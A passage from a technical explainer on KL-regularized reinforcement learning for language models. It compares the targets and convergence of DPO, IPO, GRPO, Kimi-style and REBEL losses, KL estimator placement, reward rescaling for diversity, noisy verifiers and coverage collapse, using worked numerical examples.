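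Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead blame the way training fits the target. Minimizing KL(π‖target) leads a model to concentrate on some high-probability regions and neglect others. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the idea that this divergence is mode-seeking holds when the model is too inflexible to represent the target. Dymetman's example of this has five responses, three of them right. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's ratios among right answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. His probabilities imply that the second policy has the higher objective when β is below about 0.064. If a model could represent only these two policies, weakening the anchor would make it less diverse, even though the exact target would be more diverse than the policy it chose.

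Training can preserve the ratios when these problems are absent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) simulated 100 actions, with equal rewards in two separate regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β, while self-distillation settled on a single region at every β. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing one of its own correct answers. The method's optimum tilts the base model by how much each response resembles the sampled correct answers, so two equally correct responses can receive different tilts.

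### Rescaling the reward to keep rare good answers

If the target itself lacks diversity, developers can change the reward to get a different target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which chooses rewards so that all sufficiently good responses become equally likely. It sets a threshold for a good score and picks z, the good response with the highest base probability. Every good response y then receives the reward

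U(z) + β·(log π_base(z) − log π_base(y)).

The added term exactly cancels y's disadvantage under the base model, and responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In practice, the algorithm picks z from the good responses in each training batch, so it needs no separate measure of diversity.

Suppose the threshold and β are both 1 in the running example. B is z and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises from 3 to 6.7. The new target gives A 30%, and B and C 35% each. It diverges from the base model by 1.85 nats and has an average original reward of 1.40. The ordinary frontier reaches about 1.47 at the same divergence, so treating B and C equally lowers the average reward only slightly in this example.

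MARA is riskier when the scores are unreliable. If the reward model overrates C by mistake, MARA raises C's probability from 1.3% to 35%, because it removes the disadvantage that unusual responses have under the base model. Taken literally, its target also makes every string that the reward model accepts equally likely, including huge numbers of strange ones. Training limits this problem because it rewards only responses that the model samples.

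When asked to choose 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often and kept the format correct. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user conversations with a learned reward model. They used a different reward model for the held-out evaluation and generated ten responses per prompt to measure diversity. In the table, RLOO is the ordinary training algorithm they added MARA to.

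| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward | Phrase diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

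MARA did better on held-out reward and phrase diversity, but the results don't show that it restores diversity in general. Every trained model had lower semantic diversity than the base model, and MARA with the usual KL had the lowest. The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of response are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a noticeable advantage on that measure.

The third experiment was in drug discovery, where a chemical language model had 10,000 reward evaluations to find useful molecules. On one task, an established algorithm called REINVENT found an average of 6,569 distinct molecules that scored at least 0.80, and adding MARA raised this to 6,834. On another, with a cutoff of 0.85, MARA raised the average from 1,098 to 1,235. Both gains exceed the standard deviation between runs, but they are modest. The second gain disappeared when the researchers doubled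 REINVENT's σ parameter, with REINVENT finding 1,488 molecules and MARA 1,404.

### Preference collapse

Diversity can also mean giving answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. It requires π(y) to be proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is the Bradley–Terry reward. They want it only for questions of opinion with no single correct answer.

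A KL-regularized target generally fails this standard even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an apple to an orange, and the base model suggests the apple 80% of the time. At β = 1, the target multiplies the raters' odds by the base model's odds and suggests the apple 90% of the time. Changing β can correct one comparison but not all of them. In the running example, matching the raters on B against A requires β = 0.54, while matching them on C against B requires β = 0.26.

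Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the base model gives one of two responses almost no probability, and the target does too, whatever the raters prefer. A different collapse occurs at small β, where the response preferred by a narrow majority of raters gets nearly all the probability. Strengthening the anchor reduces this second kind of collapse but makes the base model's bias matter more.

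To see how common such imbalances are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. Each base model's preference between the two was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since every additional token lowers a response's probability.

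That explanation also weakens the argument that minority opinions disappear. A single long response in favor of tea may be a billion times less likely than a short one in favor of coffee, but there are far more possible long responses. How well the target represents an opinion depends on the total probability of all responses that express it, which comparing two strings does not measure. If the base model recommends tea 40% of the time overall and the rewards favor neither drink, the target can keep tea near 40% even though most pairs of strings have very unequal probabilities.

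Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 produces a policy that matches preferences exactly, because the base model then drops out of the formula. But this policy can produce nonsense, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and the reward model does not reliably give them low enough scores. OPT-1.3B trained this way no longer produced text that read like natural language. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

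Their practical version therefore brings back the base model, applying the entropy bonus only to responses whose base probability exceeds a threshold and keeping the KL penalty for the rest. They used a KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the model's relative preferences over pairs of responses and those of the reward model. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57, while perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and average length from 108 to 254 tokens. At β = 0.1, the best result was a smaller drop in mismatch, from 1.53 to 1.33. Since this metric also compares individual strings, it does not show whether the model expressed minority opinions more often.

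## Do the training losses in use share the same target?

The training losses in use do not all share the same target. With unlimited data and a policy that can take any form, DPO, a pairwise squared loss, and ordinary policy-gradient training with a correctly placed KL penalty all have the tilted policy as their exact optimum. GRPO, IPO and the squared loss behind the Kimi models have other optima, as does ordinary policy-gradient training when the penalty is added in a common but incorrect way. The differences can be large. If the base model answers correctly 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the tilted policy is right 65% of the time, while one idealized version of GRPO converges to a policy that is right almost always.

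### DPO and unanimous preferences

DPO fits the tilted-policy formula, solved for the reward, to the raters' choices. Subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels Z:

U(y₁) − U(y₂) = β·[log(π_β(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π_β(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))].

Let h be the expression in square brackets, with the trained policy π in place of π_β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y₁ with probability σ(U(y₁) − U(y₂)), so DPO treats σ(β·h) as the policy's prediction of the rater's choice. With y₁ as the chosen response, training minimizes the average of

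−log σ(β·h).

This is logistic regression, and with enough data its predictions match the raters' preference rates. In the running example, raters prefer B to A 73.1% of the time, so the loss is lowest when β·h = 1, which is the true reward difference. If the comparisons link all the responses, the optimum is the tilted policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

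Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the equivalence. By their theorem, DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the tilted policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. C and B violate this condition at β = 1, because raters prefer C but the tilted policy produces B 40 times as often. But the derivation above does not need the condition, and DPO's optimum has the same log-odds of C against B as the tilted policy, −3.70. Yang and colleagues do establish that the DPO loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This is a property of the shared target, and the constraints they add to prevent it change that target.

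Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose that B beats A in every comparison in the data. The loss −log σ(β·h) then keeps falling as h grows, so its minimum is at infinity for every positive β. The optimal policy therefore never produces A, however strong the KL penalty is. Such data is common because many datasets compare each pair only once, so one response wins every comparison. Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the fitted reward difference would also be infinite. In practice, the differences stay finite because one network scores many responses and its training is stopped early.

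Their replacement, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability directly instead of converting it to a reward. Its target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β),

where P(y ≻ μ) is the response's win rate against μ, the policy that generated the data. This resembles the equilibrium equation for preference games, but the opponent is fixed, so the formula is explicit. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest at a finite h even when every rater agrees.

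The next table compares the two optima when the data contains only A and B. The base model's odds of B over A are 0.43.

| How often B beats A in the data | β | Odds of B over A, DPO | Odds of B over A, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| 73.1% | 0.1 | 9,408 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.1 | ∞ | 63 |

IPO keeps the KL penalty effective, but its target differs from the tilted policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. At the same β, IPO also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy.

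Neither loss constrains the probability of responses outside the data, because h depends only on ratios between compared responses. If no comparison includes C, it can have any probability at the optimum. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) concludes that an optimal DPO policy can give high probability to tokens that never appear in preferred responses. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch et al. that even the preferred responses can end up with almost no probability.

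### Putting the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the policy and estimate the KL divergence from those samples. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response. The usual estimators, which John Schulman described in 2020, are

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½·(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the per-response penalty from the first section, whose average is exactly the KL divergence. k3 has the same average, because ρ averages to 1. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. k2 is only approximately right on average.

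But an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. When developers put an estimator k in the reward, the software treats its value as a constant and subtracts β times it from the response's score. The penalty's gradient is then the average of k·∇log π. When they put k in the loss, the software differentiates the estimator itself, which gives the average of ∇k. This leaves out the effect of changing the policy on which responses it samples. The correct gradient of the estimator's average is the sum of the two.

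The two-response example from the first section shows the effect. The base model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current policy gives each 50% of the time. The gradients below are with respect to the policy's log-odds of B. The exact gradient of the KL divergence is 0.347.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient in reward | Gradient in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
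| k1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.347 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.077 | 0.347 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.300 |

k1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss, where its average gradient is zero for every policy. k2 is the reverse, at least when the policy makes a single choice among complete responses.

k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the base model. Suppose that the policy gives A only 10% of the time. k3 is then 4.92 for A and 0.73 for B, so the penalty falls mainly on A, the response that the policy already gives too rarely.

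k3 in the loss has a stable optimum, but it is the wrong one. Its gradient of 0.300 is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). With plain rewards, the target is therefore the forward-KL policy from the previous section, which in the running example gives C far more probability than the tilted policy does. For text, the reversal applies to each token's distribution separately, in the contexts that the policy itself produces.

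In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. They used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable, with the best final accuracy |
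| k1 in loss | Often unstable; otherwise similar to having no penalty |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Stable, with lower accuracy than k1 in reward |

With Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The failures match the gradient calculation well, but the gap between the two stable configurations is harder to interpret because the same β allows different amounts of movement under the two divergences. Lower values of β raised accuracy in both configurations, so part of the gap may come from a weaker effective penalty.

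The same two configurations were stable in asynchronous training, where responses come from an older copy of the policy and none of the four configurations gives an exact gradient. Shah and colleagues found that training without a penalty was unstable in this setting. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the weights needed to correct for older samples and find that GRPO's KL term lacks them. Their corrected method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on the AIME mathematics competitions, but it also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone.

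### What GRPO's normalized rewards aim at

GRPO departs from the tilted policy by putting k3 in the loss and by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a large group, if the policy is right with probability p, this division widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the normalized updates follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p.

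Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, isolates the effect of normalization by assuming an exact KL penalty toward a fixed base model and no clipping. Each round normalizes rewards using the last policy's success probability pₙ and then solves the resulting fixed-anchor problem:

log(pₙ₊₁/(1 − pₙ₊₁)) = log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/(β·√(pₙ(1 − pₙ) + ε)).

Here p_ref is the base model's success probability, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With unnormalized rewards, the last term would be 1/β. With normalization, it is at least about 2/β, so GRPO's target policy has a higher success rate at the same β.

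A fixed point p* is a success probability that the update leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above p_ref, and that the updates converge to p* from nearby if, ignoring ε,

β > |2p* − 1| / (2·√(p*(1 − p*))).

Suppose p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1. The success probability rises from 20% to 75%, then falls to 72% and 70% before settling at 68%. The condition holds because its right-hand side is 0.39. The tilted policy's success probability would be 40%.

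When success is rare and the penalty is strong, the updates can fail to converge. For p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, there is a fixed point at a success rate of 0.9%, but convergence requires β above 5.3. The success rates in the first three rounds are about 35%, 0.2% and 14%. A rare success receives a very large normalized reward, which makes success common and so shrinks the reward in the next round.

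The target can also jump as β changes. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the only fixed point is a policy that is right practically 100% of the time. At β = 1, the objective 2·arcsin(√p) − β·KL has two local optima. The policy that is right 68% of the time has a value of 1.40, and the policy that is always right has a higher value of 1.53. Unlike the ordinary objective, which is concave and has a single optimum, this one is not concave.

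Mroueh tested the theory on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and β = 0.1. After one pass through the training data, success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this β, the fixed point is a success rate above 99.99% for every question that the base model solves at least once in a thousand attempts, so the model was still far from the theoretical target.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, keep the k3 penalty that GRPO actually uses, and also ignore clipping. They look for stationary policies, meaning policies that the update leaves unchanged, and find that every response with positive probability satisfies

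π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the response's expected normalized reward minus the policy's average. A appears on the right and depends on π, so this is generally an equation to solve rather than an explicit formula. When there are only two answers and one always scores higher, it has closed-form solutions. With groups of two, the better answer has probability

½·(1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4β·p_ref)),

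and with very large groups it has probability

(2β²·p_ref + 1 + √(1 + 4β²·p_ref·(1 − p_ref))) / (2(1 + β²)).

The table gives the probability of the right answer for p_ref = 0.2 and rewards of 1 and 0. In the third column, training starts from the base model.

| β | Tilted policy | Normalized, exact KL | Normalized, k3 in loss, large groups | Normalized, k3 in loss, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
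| 1 | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.670 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | ≈ 1 | 0.871 | 0.653 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | ≈ 1 | 0.994 | 0.922 |

Neither closed form depends on the size of the reward difference, so an answer that scores 0.01 higher has the same target probability as one that scores 10 higher.

The base model also has much less influence. With large groups, the better answer's probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare that answer was under the base model. If its base probability is 0.1%, it rises to 50% at β = 1, compared with 0.27% under the tilted policy for a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in a popular training library, the lower bound is 99.8%.

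They also show that two changes together restore the tilted policy. The first is to multiply the penalty by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples, so that the penalty's gradient equals that of KL(π‖π_ref). The second is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. With both changes, the effective penalty weight for groups of G responses is β·G/(G − 1), because each group average includes the response's own reward.

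Moving the penalty into the reward is not enough on its own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that if developers subtract the penalty before normalization, the division in that step rescales the penalty too, by an amount that depends on how much the divergence varies within the group.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Automatic checks of answers are often wrong, for example when a faulty program passes an incomplete set of tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a verifier's quality as J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model of GRPO without an anchor, wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive, right answers eventually disappear if J is negative, and there is no systematic change if J is zero. Noise that leaves J positive slows training but does not change where it ends.

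In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python problems with the verifier's decisions flipped at random. The base model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
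| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0. The claim that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy remains untested, because training stopped after two passes through the data.

With an anchor, training settles between the extremes of always right and always wrong instead of reaching one of them. This is easiest to see with unnormalized rewards, where the tilted policy's log-odds of being right are the base model's plus J/β, and J is the average reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. If the base model is right 20% of the time (p_ref = 0.2) and β = 0.5, the target policy is right 65% of the time for a perfect verifier (J = 1), 31% for J = 0.3 and 17% for J = −0.1. With an anchor, noise therefore changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

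For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive a single stable equilibrium, which is better than the base model if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero and worse if J is negative. As β approaches zero, the all-or-nothing outcome returns. The direction of the shift from the base model is more certain than its exact size. In their equation, the reward's effect contains the factor p(1 − p) twice and the penalty's effect contains it once, so the equilibrium differs from Mroueh's fixed point even for a perfect verifier. Their experiments all used β = 0, so they did not test this part of the theory.

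### Squared losses and the mean-reward shortcut

Another family of methods fits the tilted policy by regression. With the latest policy πₜ as the anchor, the logarithm of the closed form is

β·log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) = U(y) − β·log Z.

Training can sample responses from πₜ and minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The exact optimum is the tilted policy, but β·log Z is hard to estimate from a few samples. The method behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models replaces β·log Z with the average reward under πₜ.

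The average reward is lower than β·log Z unless all rewards are equal. In the running example at β = 1, the average reward is 0.302 and β·log Z is 0.427. If the regression uses the average reward, its target "probabilities" add up to 1.13 rather than 1, so no policy can fit them exactly.

To see what the best compromise is, let X be the left side minus the right side, with the average reward in place of β·log Z. The reward terms cancel on average, so the mean of X under πₜ is −β·KL(πₜ‖π). The mean of any squared quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, which gives the decomposition that Huang and colleagues use:

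loss = Var(X) + β²·KL(πₜ‖π)².

The variance is zero only for the tilted policy. The squared KL term pulls the solution back toward the previous policy, πₜ, because that is the only policy where the term is zero.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, solve for the exact optimum. It is the policy that maximizes

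E[U] − β·KL(π‖πₜ) − (λ′/(2β))·χ²(π‖πₜ),

where χ² is the average under πₜ of (π/πₜ − 1)², and λ′ is a constant that depends on the rewards and πₜ. (It is unrelated to the tilt λ.) The χ² term penalizes large increases in probability much more than KL does. In the running example, the optimum gives A 48.4%, B 50.9% and C 0.7%, compared with 45.7%, 53.0% and 1.3% for the tilted policy. C loses the most because its probability was rising the most.

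The effect is much larger when successes are rare and β is small. If πₜ is right 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the tilted policy is right 99.96% of the time, but the optimum with the mean-reward shortcut is right only about 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues argue that this smaller shift makes training more robust, because an estimate of Z from a few samples can be badly wrong. In their mathematics experiments, the method outperformed GRPO.

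The bias matters less here than it would with a fixed anchor, where the χ² term would permanently change the target. Each round still raises the odds of better responses, and resetting the anchor lets the next round continue from there. Huang and colleagues prove that the Kimi-style method can approach the highest reward, but their proof controls the bias by using a larger β, which requires more rounds.

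The Rebel loss avoids the problem by using pairs of responses. It regresses the difference between two responses' log-ratios on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels as it does in DPO. Because it uses numerical rewards instead of choices, unanimous preferences do not create infinite targets. Huang and colleagues show that when both responses come from πₜ, the loss's exact optimum is the tilted policy.

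The table lists the exact target of each loss. "Fixed" describes the basic version, since developers can also reset the anchor between rounds.

| Loss | Anchor | Exact target | Source of bias relative to the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, k1 in reward | Fixed | Tilted policy | None if samples come from the current policy |
| Policy gradient, k3 in loss | Fixed | Forward-KL optimum, β·π_ref/(Λ − U) | The gradient belongs to KL(π_ref‖π) |
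| DPO | Fixed | Tilted policy, if Bradley–Terry holds | Unanimous data implies infinite reward differences |
| IPO | Fixed | Base model tilted by win rates against the data | Win rates replace rewards |
| GRPO | Fixed | π_ref/(1 − A/β) | Division by the standard deviation, and k3 in the loss |
| Kimi-style squared loss | Latest policy | Optimum with KL and χ² penalties | Average reward replaces β·log Z |
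| Rebel, with samples from πₜ | Latest policy | Tilted policy for that round | None |

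## Can training reach the target?

Training can reach its target, but it may need exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a base model that often gives the best response. Huang and colleagues prove this for plain gradient ascent with a fixed anchor or with no anchor. They also prove that a strong penalty combined with frequent anchor resets avoids the problem in a simplified class of models. Resets have improved some language models, but no experiment has shown that the theory explains why.

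### Why a unique target can be hard to find

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so every small improvement to them leads toward the target. But training adjusts a network's weights, and the objective is not concave in them.

Training can be very slow when the policy is far from the optimum. In the simplest model that shows this, each response has one adjustable number, a logit, and a probability proportional to the exponential of that logit. Suppose there are two responses, with rewards 0 and 1, and no KL penalty. The average reward is then an S-shaped function of the difference between the logits, with slope p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response. The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001.

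With more responses, gradient ascent changes the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y)·(Q(y) − average Q), where Q(y) = U(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Q is the reward adjusted for the penalty. Because of the factor π(y), a rare response gains slowly however good it is.

In the running example without a penalty, B's logit initially rises about 77 times as fast as C's, although C has three times the reward. B displaces A, and the average reward climbs from 0.30 to almost exactly 1 while C's probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.006%. C eventually overtakes B, but this takes about 44,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.2.

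### Coverage and its collapse

C was already rare in that example. Huang and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to a response that starts out common. They measure a policy's coverage by

C(π) = the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses),

where the probability is the total for all responses with the highest reward. For a single prompt, this is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so a smaller number means better coverage.

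If the base model has good coverage, it is easy to find a best response by sampling. With a coverage of 6 on a single prompt, 26 samples include at least one best response more than 99% of the time. For coverage C, picking the highest-scoring of N samples (best-of-N) fails with probability at most C/N. Ideally, training would do about as well from the same base model.

The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. Choose a permitted shortfall in reward, ε, of at most 1/64. The problem has a single prompt and these responses:

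| Response | Reward | Base probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| At least 1/ε worthless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total, split equally |

The model has one logit per response, the gradients are exact, and the learning rate α is at most 1/5. If the policy is within ε of the highest reward from step T onward, then at some earlier step its coverage was between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)). The number of steps also satisfies

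T ≥ e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630·α·√ε).

This holds for any penalty weight. Without a penalty, the bound rises to T ≥ (2/(315α))·e^(1/(16ε)). At the largest permitted learning rate, the formulas give these values.

| Shortfall ε | Worst coverage on the way | Minimum steps, any penalty | Minimum steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 to 37 | less than 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
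| 0.0001 | 10 billion to 220 billion | 57 billion | 10²⁷⁰ |

The theorem therefore puts almost no restriction on a developer who accepts a 1% shortfall, but its bounds become enormous as the shortfall shrinks.

The collapse begins with the second-best response, which is twice as common as the best one and has nearly the same reward. Its logit therefore rises about twice as fast, and the gap widens as the second-best response becomes more common. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit hardly moves. The second-best response gains probability at the expense of all the others, including the best. Average reward still rises during this phase, because replacing worthless responses with nearly perfect ones raises it far more than losing a response that is better by 3ε lowers it. Once the worthless responses are almost gone, only that small difference favors the best response, and its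 effect on the gradient is multiplied by the best response's tiny probability.

A KL penalty should resist this by pulling the model toward the base model, which gives the best response a sixth of the time, but a penalty strong enough to help would also change the target. The target's odds of the best response against the second best are ½·exp(3ε/β), and they must be at least 2 to 1 for the target to come within ε of the highest reward. So β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε, which is 0.0022 when ε = 0.001. Even after the best response has become 1,000 times rarer, a penalty this weak adds only about 0.015 to its adjusted reward, and the gradient multiplies this by the response's probability, about 1 in 6,000. A penalty of β = 0.1 would act sooner, but its target gives the best response only about a third of the time.

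How much this matters depends on the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses. In the theorem's problem at ε = 0.001, a policy stuck on the second-best response still gets a reward of 0.997. To make the collapse more visible, Huang and colleagues also simulated a version with a second-best reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 1/16 for the best response. With a fixed anchor and β ≈ 0.04, REINFORCE went through a long plateau and reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

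### Strong penalties with frequent resets

Their remedy, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), is the full-reset scheme from the section on moving anchors, except that each round only approximates its tilted policy, using any suitable loss. If every round were exact, the policy would follow the mirror-descent path derived earlier, and the best responses would become more likely on every prompt in every round. The difficulty is that errors compound. Huang and colleagues prove that the scheme still works if each new policy is close enough to that round's target:

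KL(πₜ₊₁‖targetₜ) ≤ 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)),

where C is the base model's coverage and T is the number of rounds. The final policy's reward is then within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did.

The required accuracy is very high. With C = 6, β = 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.01, the method needs 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. In this case, "most prompts" means at least 80% of them.

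Each round is still easier than the original problem. A strong penalty keeps the round's target close to the anchor, so no response that matters to the target is very rare under the current policy. The gradient can be small either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it almost never produces the responses it should learn from. Keeping the probability ratios bounded rules out the second case. The penalty can be strong because it now determines only how far the policy moves in each round, not where training ends.

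In the simulation above, resetting the anchor every 100 steps with β ≈ 1.3 reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps, compared with 7,364 for the fixed anchor. Resetting it every 10 steps took 520. These speedups are useful, but the researchers designed the problem to show the effect, and both methods used exact gradients.

### What the guarantees cost

To count samples and gradient steps, Huang and colleagues assume a softmax-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(φ(x, y)·θ). Here φ is a fixed list of d features and training adjusts only the weights θ, which resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. They also assume that the reward is a linear function of the same features.

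The analysis covers simplified versions of several algorithms already in use. The PPO-like version samples a batch of responses from the anchor and takes many gradient steps on that batch, weighting each response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the anchor. The Kimi-like and REBEL-like versions use the squared losses from the previous section. In the table, B bounds the size of the reward, and the entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

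| Version | Penalty weight β | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-like, no clipping | B | C·B³/ε³ | d·C·B³/ε³ |
| Kimi-like, average reward | C^(1/4)·B^(3/2)/ε^(1/2) | C^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d·C^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) |
| Kimi-like, estimated normalizer | B | C·B³/ε³ | d·C^(3/2)·B⁴/ε⁴ |
| REBEL-like | B/log(2C) | C·B³/ε³ | C·B³/ε³ |

All these counts are polynomial in 1/ε and the base model's coverage, whereas the lower bound for REINFORCE is exponential. Huang and colleagues call algorithms with such polynomial counts coverage-preserving. Polynomial counts can still be very large. Cutting the shortfall tenfold multiplies the PPO-like version's steps by 1,000. Even if the omitted constants were all 1, its guaranteed step count would be lower than the lower bound for REINFORCE with a weak penalty only for shortfalls below about 0.0001.

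One Kimi-like version uses the average reward in place of the unknown normalizer. This requires more rounds because of the stronger penalty described in the previous section, but it makes the loss convex in the weights. The other version estimates the normalizer, which allows a weaker penalty but requires many more samples per prompt. Xu and colleagues warn of instability when β is small. The theorem's β is comparable to the size of the reward, which avoids this problem.

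The REBEL-like version has the cleanest guarantee. The loss on each batch is a convex quadratic, and the number of samples required grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

A PPO-like method that keeps the KL penalty and adds clipping needs a limited number of samples, even for policies that are not linear, because clipping caps the influence of any one response. This result assumes that some optimizer solves each round, and it doesn't cover how many gradient steps that takes. It is still unknown whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse.

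The sample counts may also be far from the best possible. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that when the reference policy has good coverage, a two-stage sampling method can solve the KL-regularized problem with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, for small enough ε. Their result bounds the number of samples needed but not the number of gradient steps, so it is compatible with coverage collapse.

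### How far the theory applies

The lower bound shows that at least one bad problem exists, but not how common such problems are. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist in more complicated settings, but they do not measure it in a language model. Their construction gives every response its own logit. In a real network, reinforcing one good answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, which could protect a rare best response or suppress it further.

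They also warn that online DPO is prone to the same collapse if it keeps the base model as its reference, because it has the same target as REINFORCE with a fixed anchor. The theorem does not establish this, because online DPO follows a different gradient and may approach that target along a different path.

The positive results also have limits. The step counts apply only to softmax-linear policies, and the analysis treats each response as a single choice with a single reward. It leaves out the token-by-token structure of text, where probability ratios for complete responses can be very large, and tasks in which an agent acts many times. Most importantly, coverage refers to the responses that score highest on the training reward, so if that reward is wrong, preserving coverage keeps the responses it overrates within the policy's reach.

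### ProRL's resets

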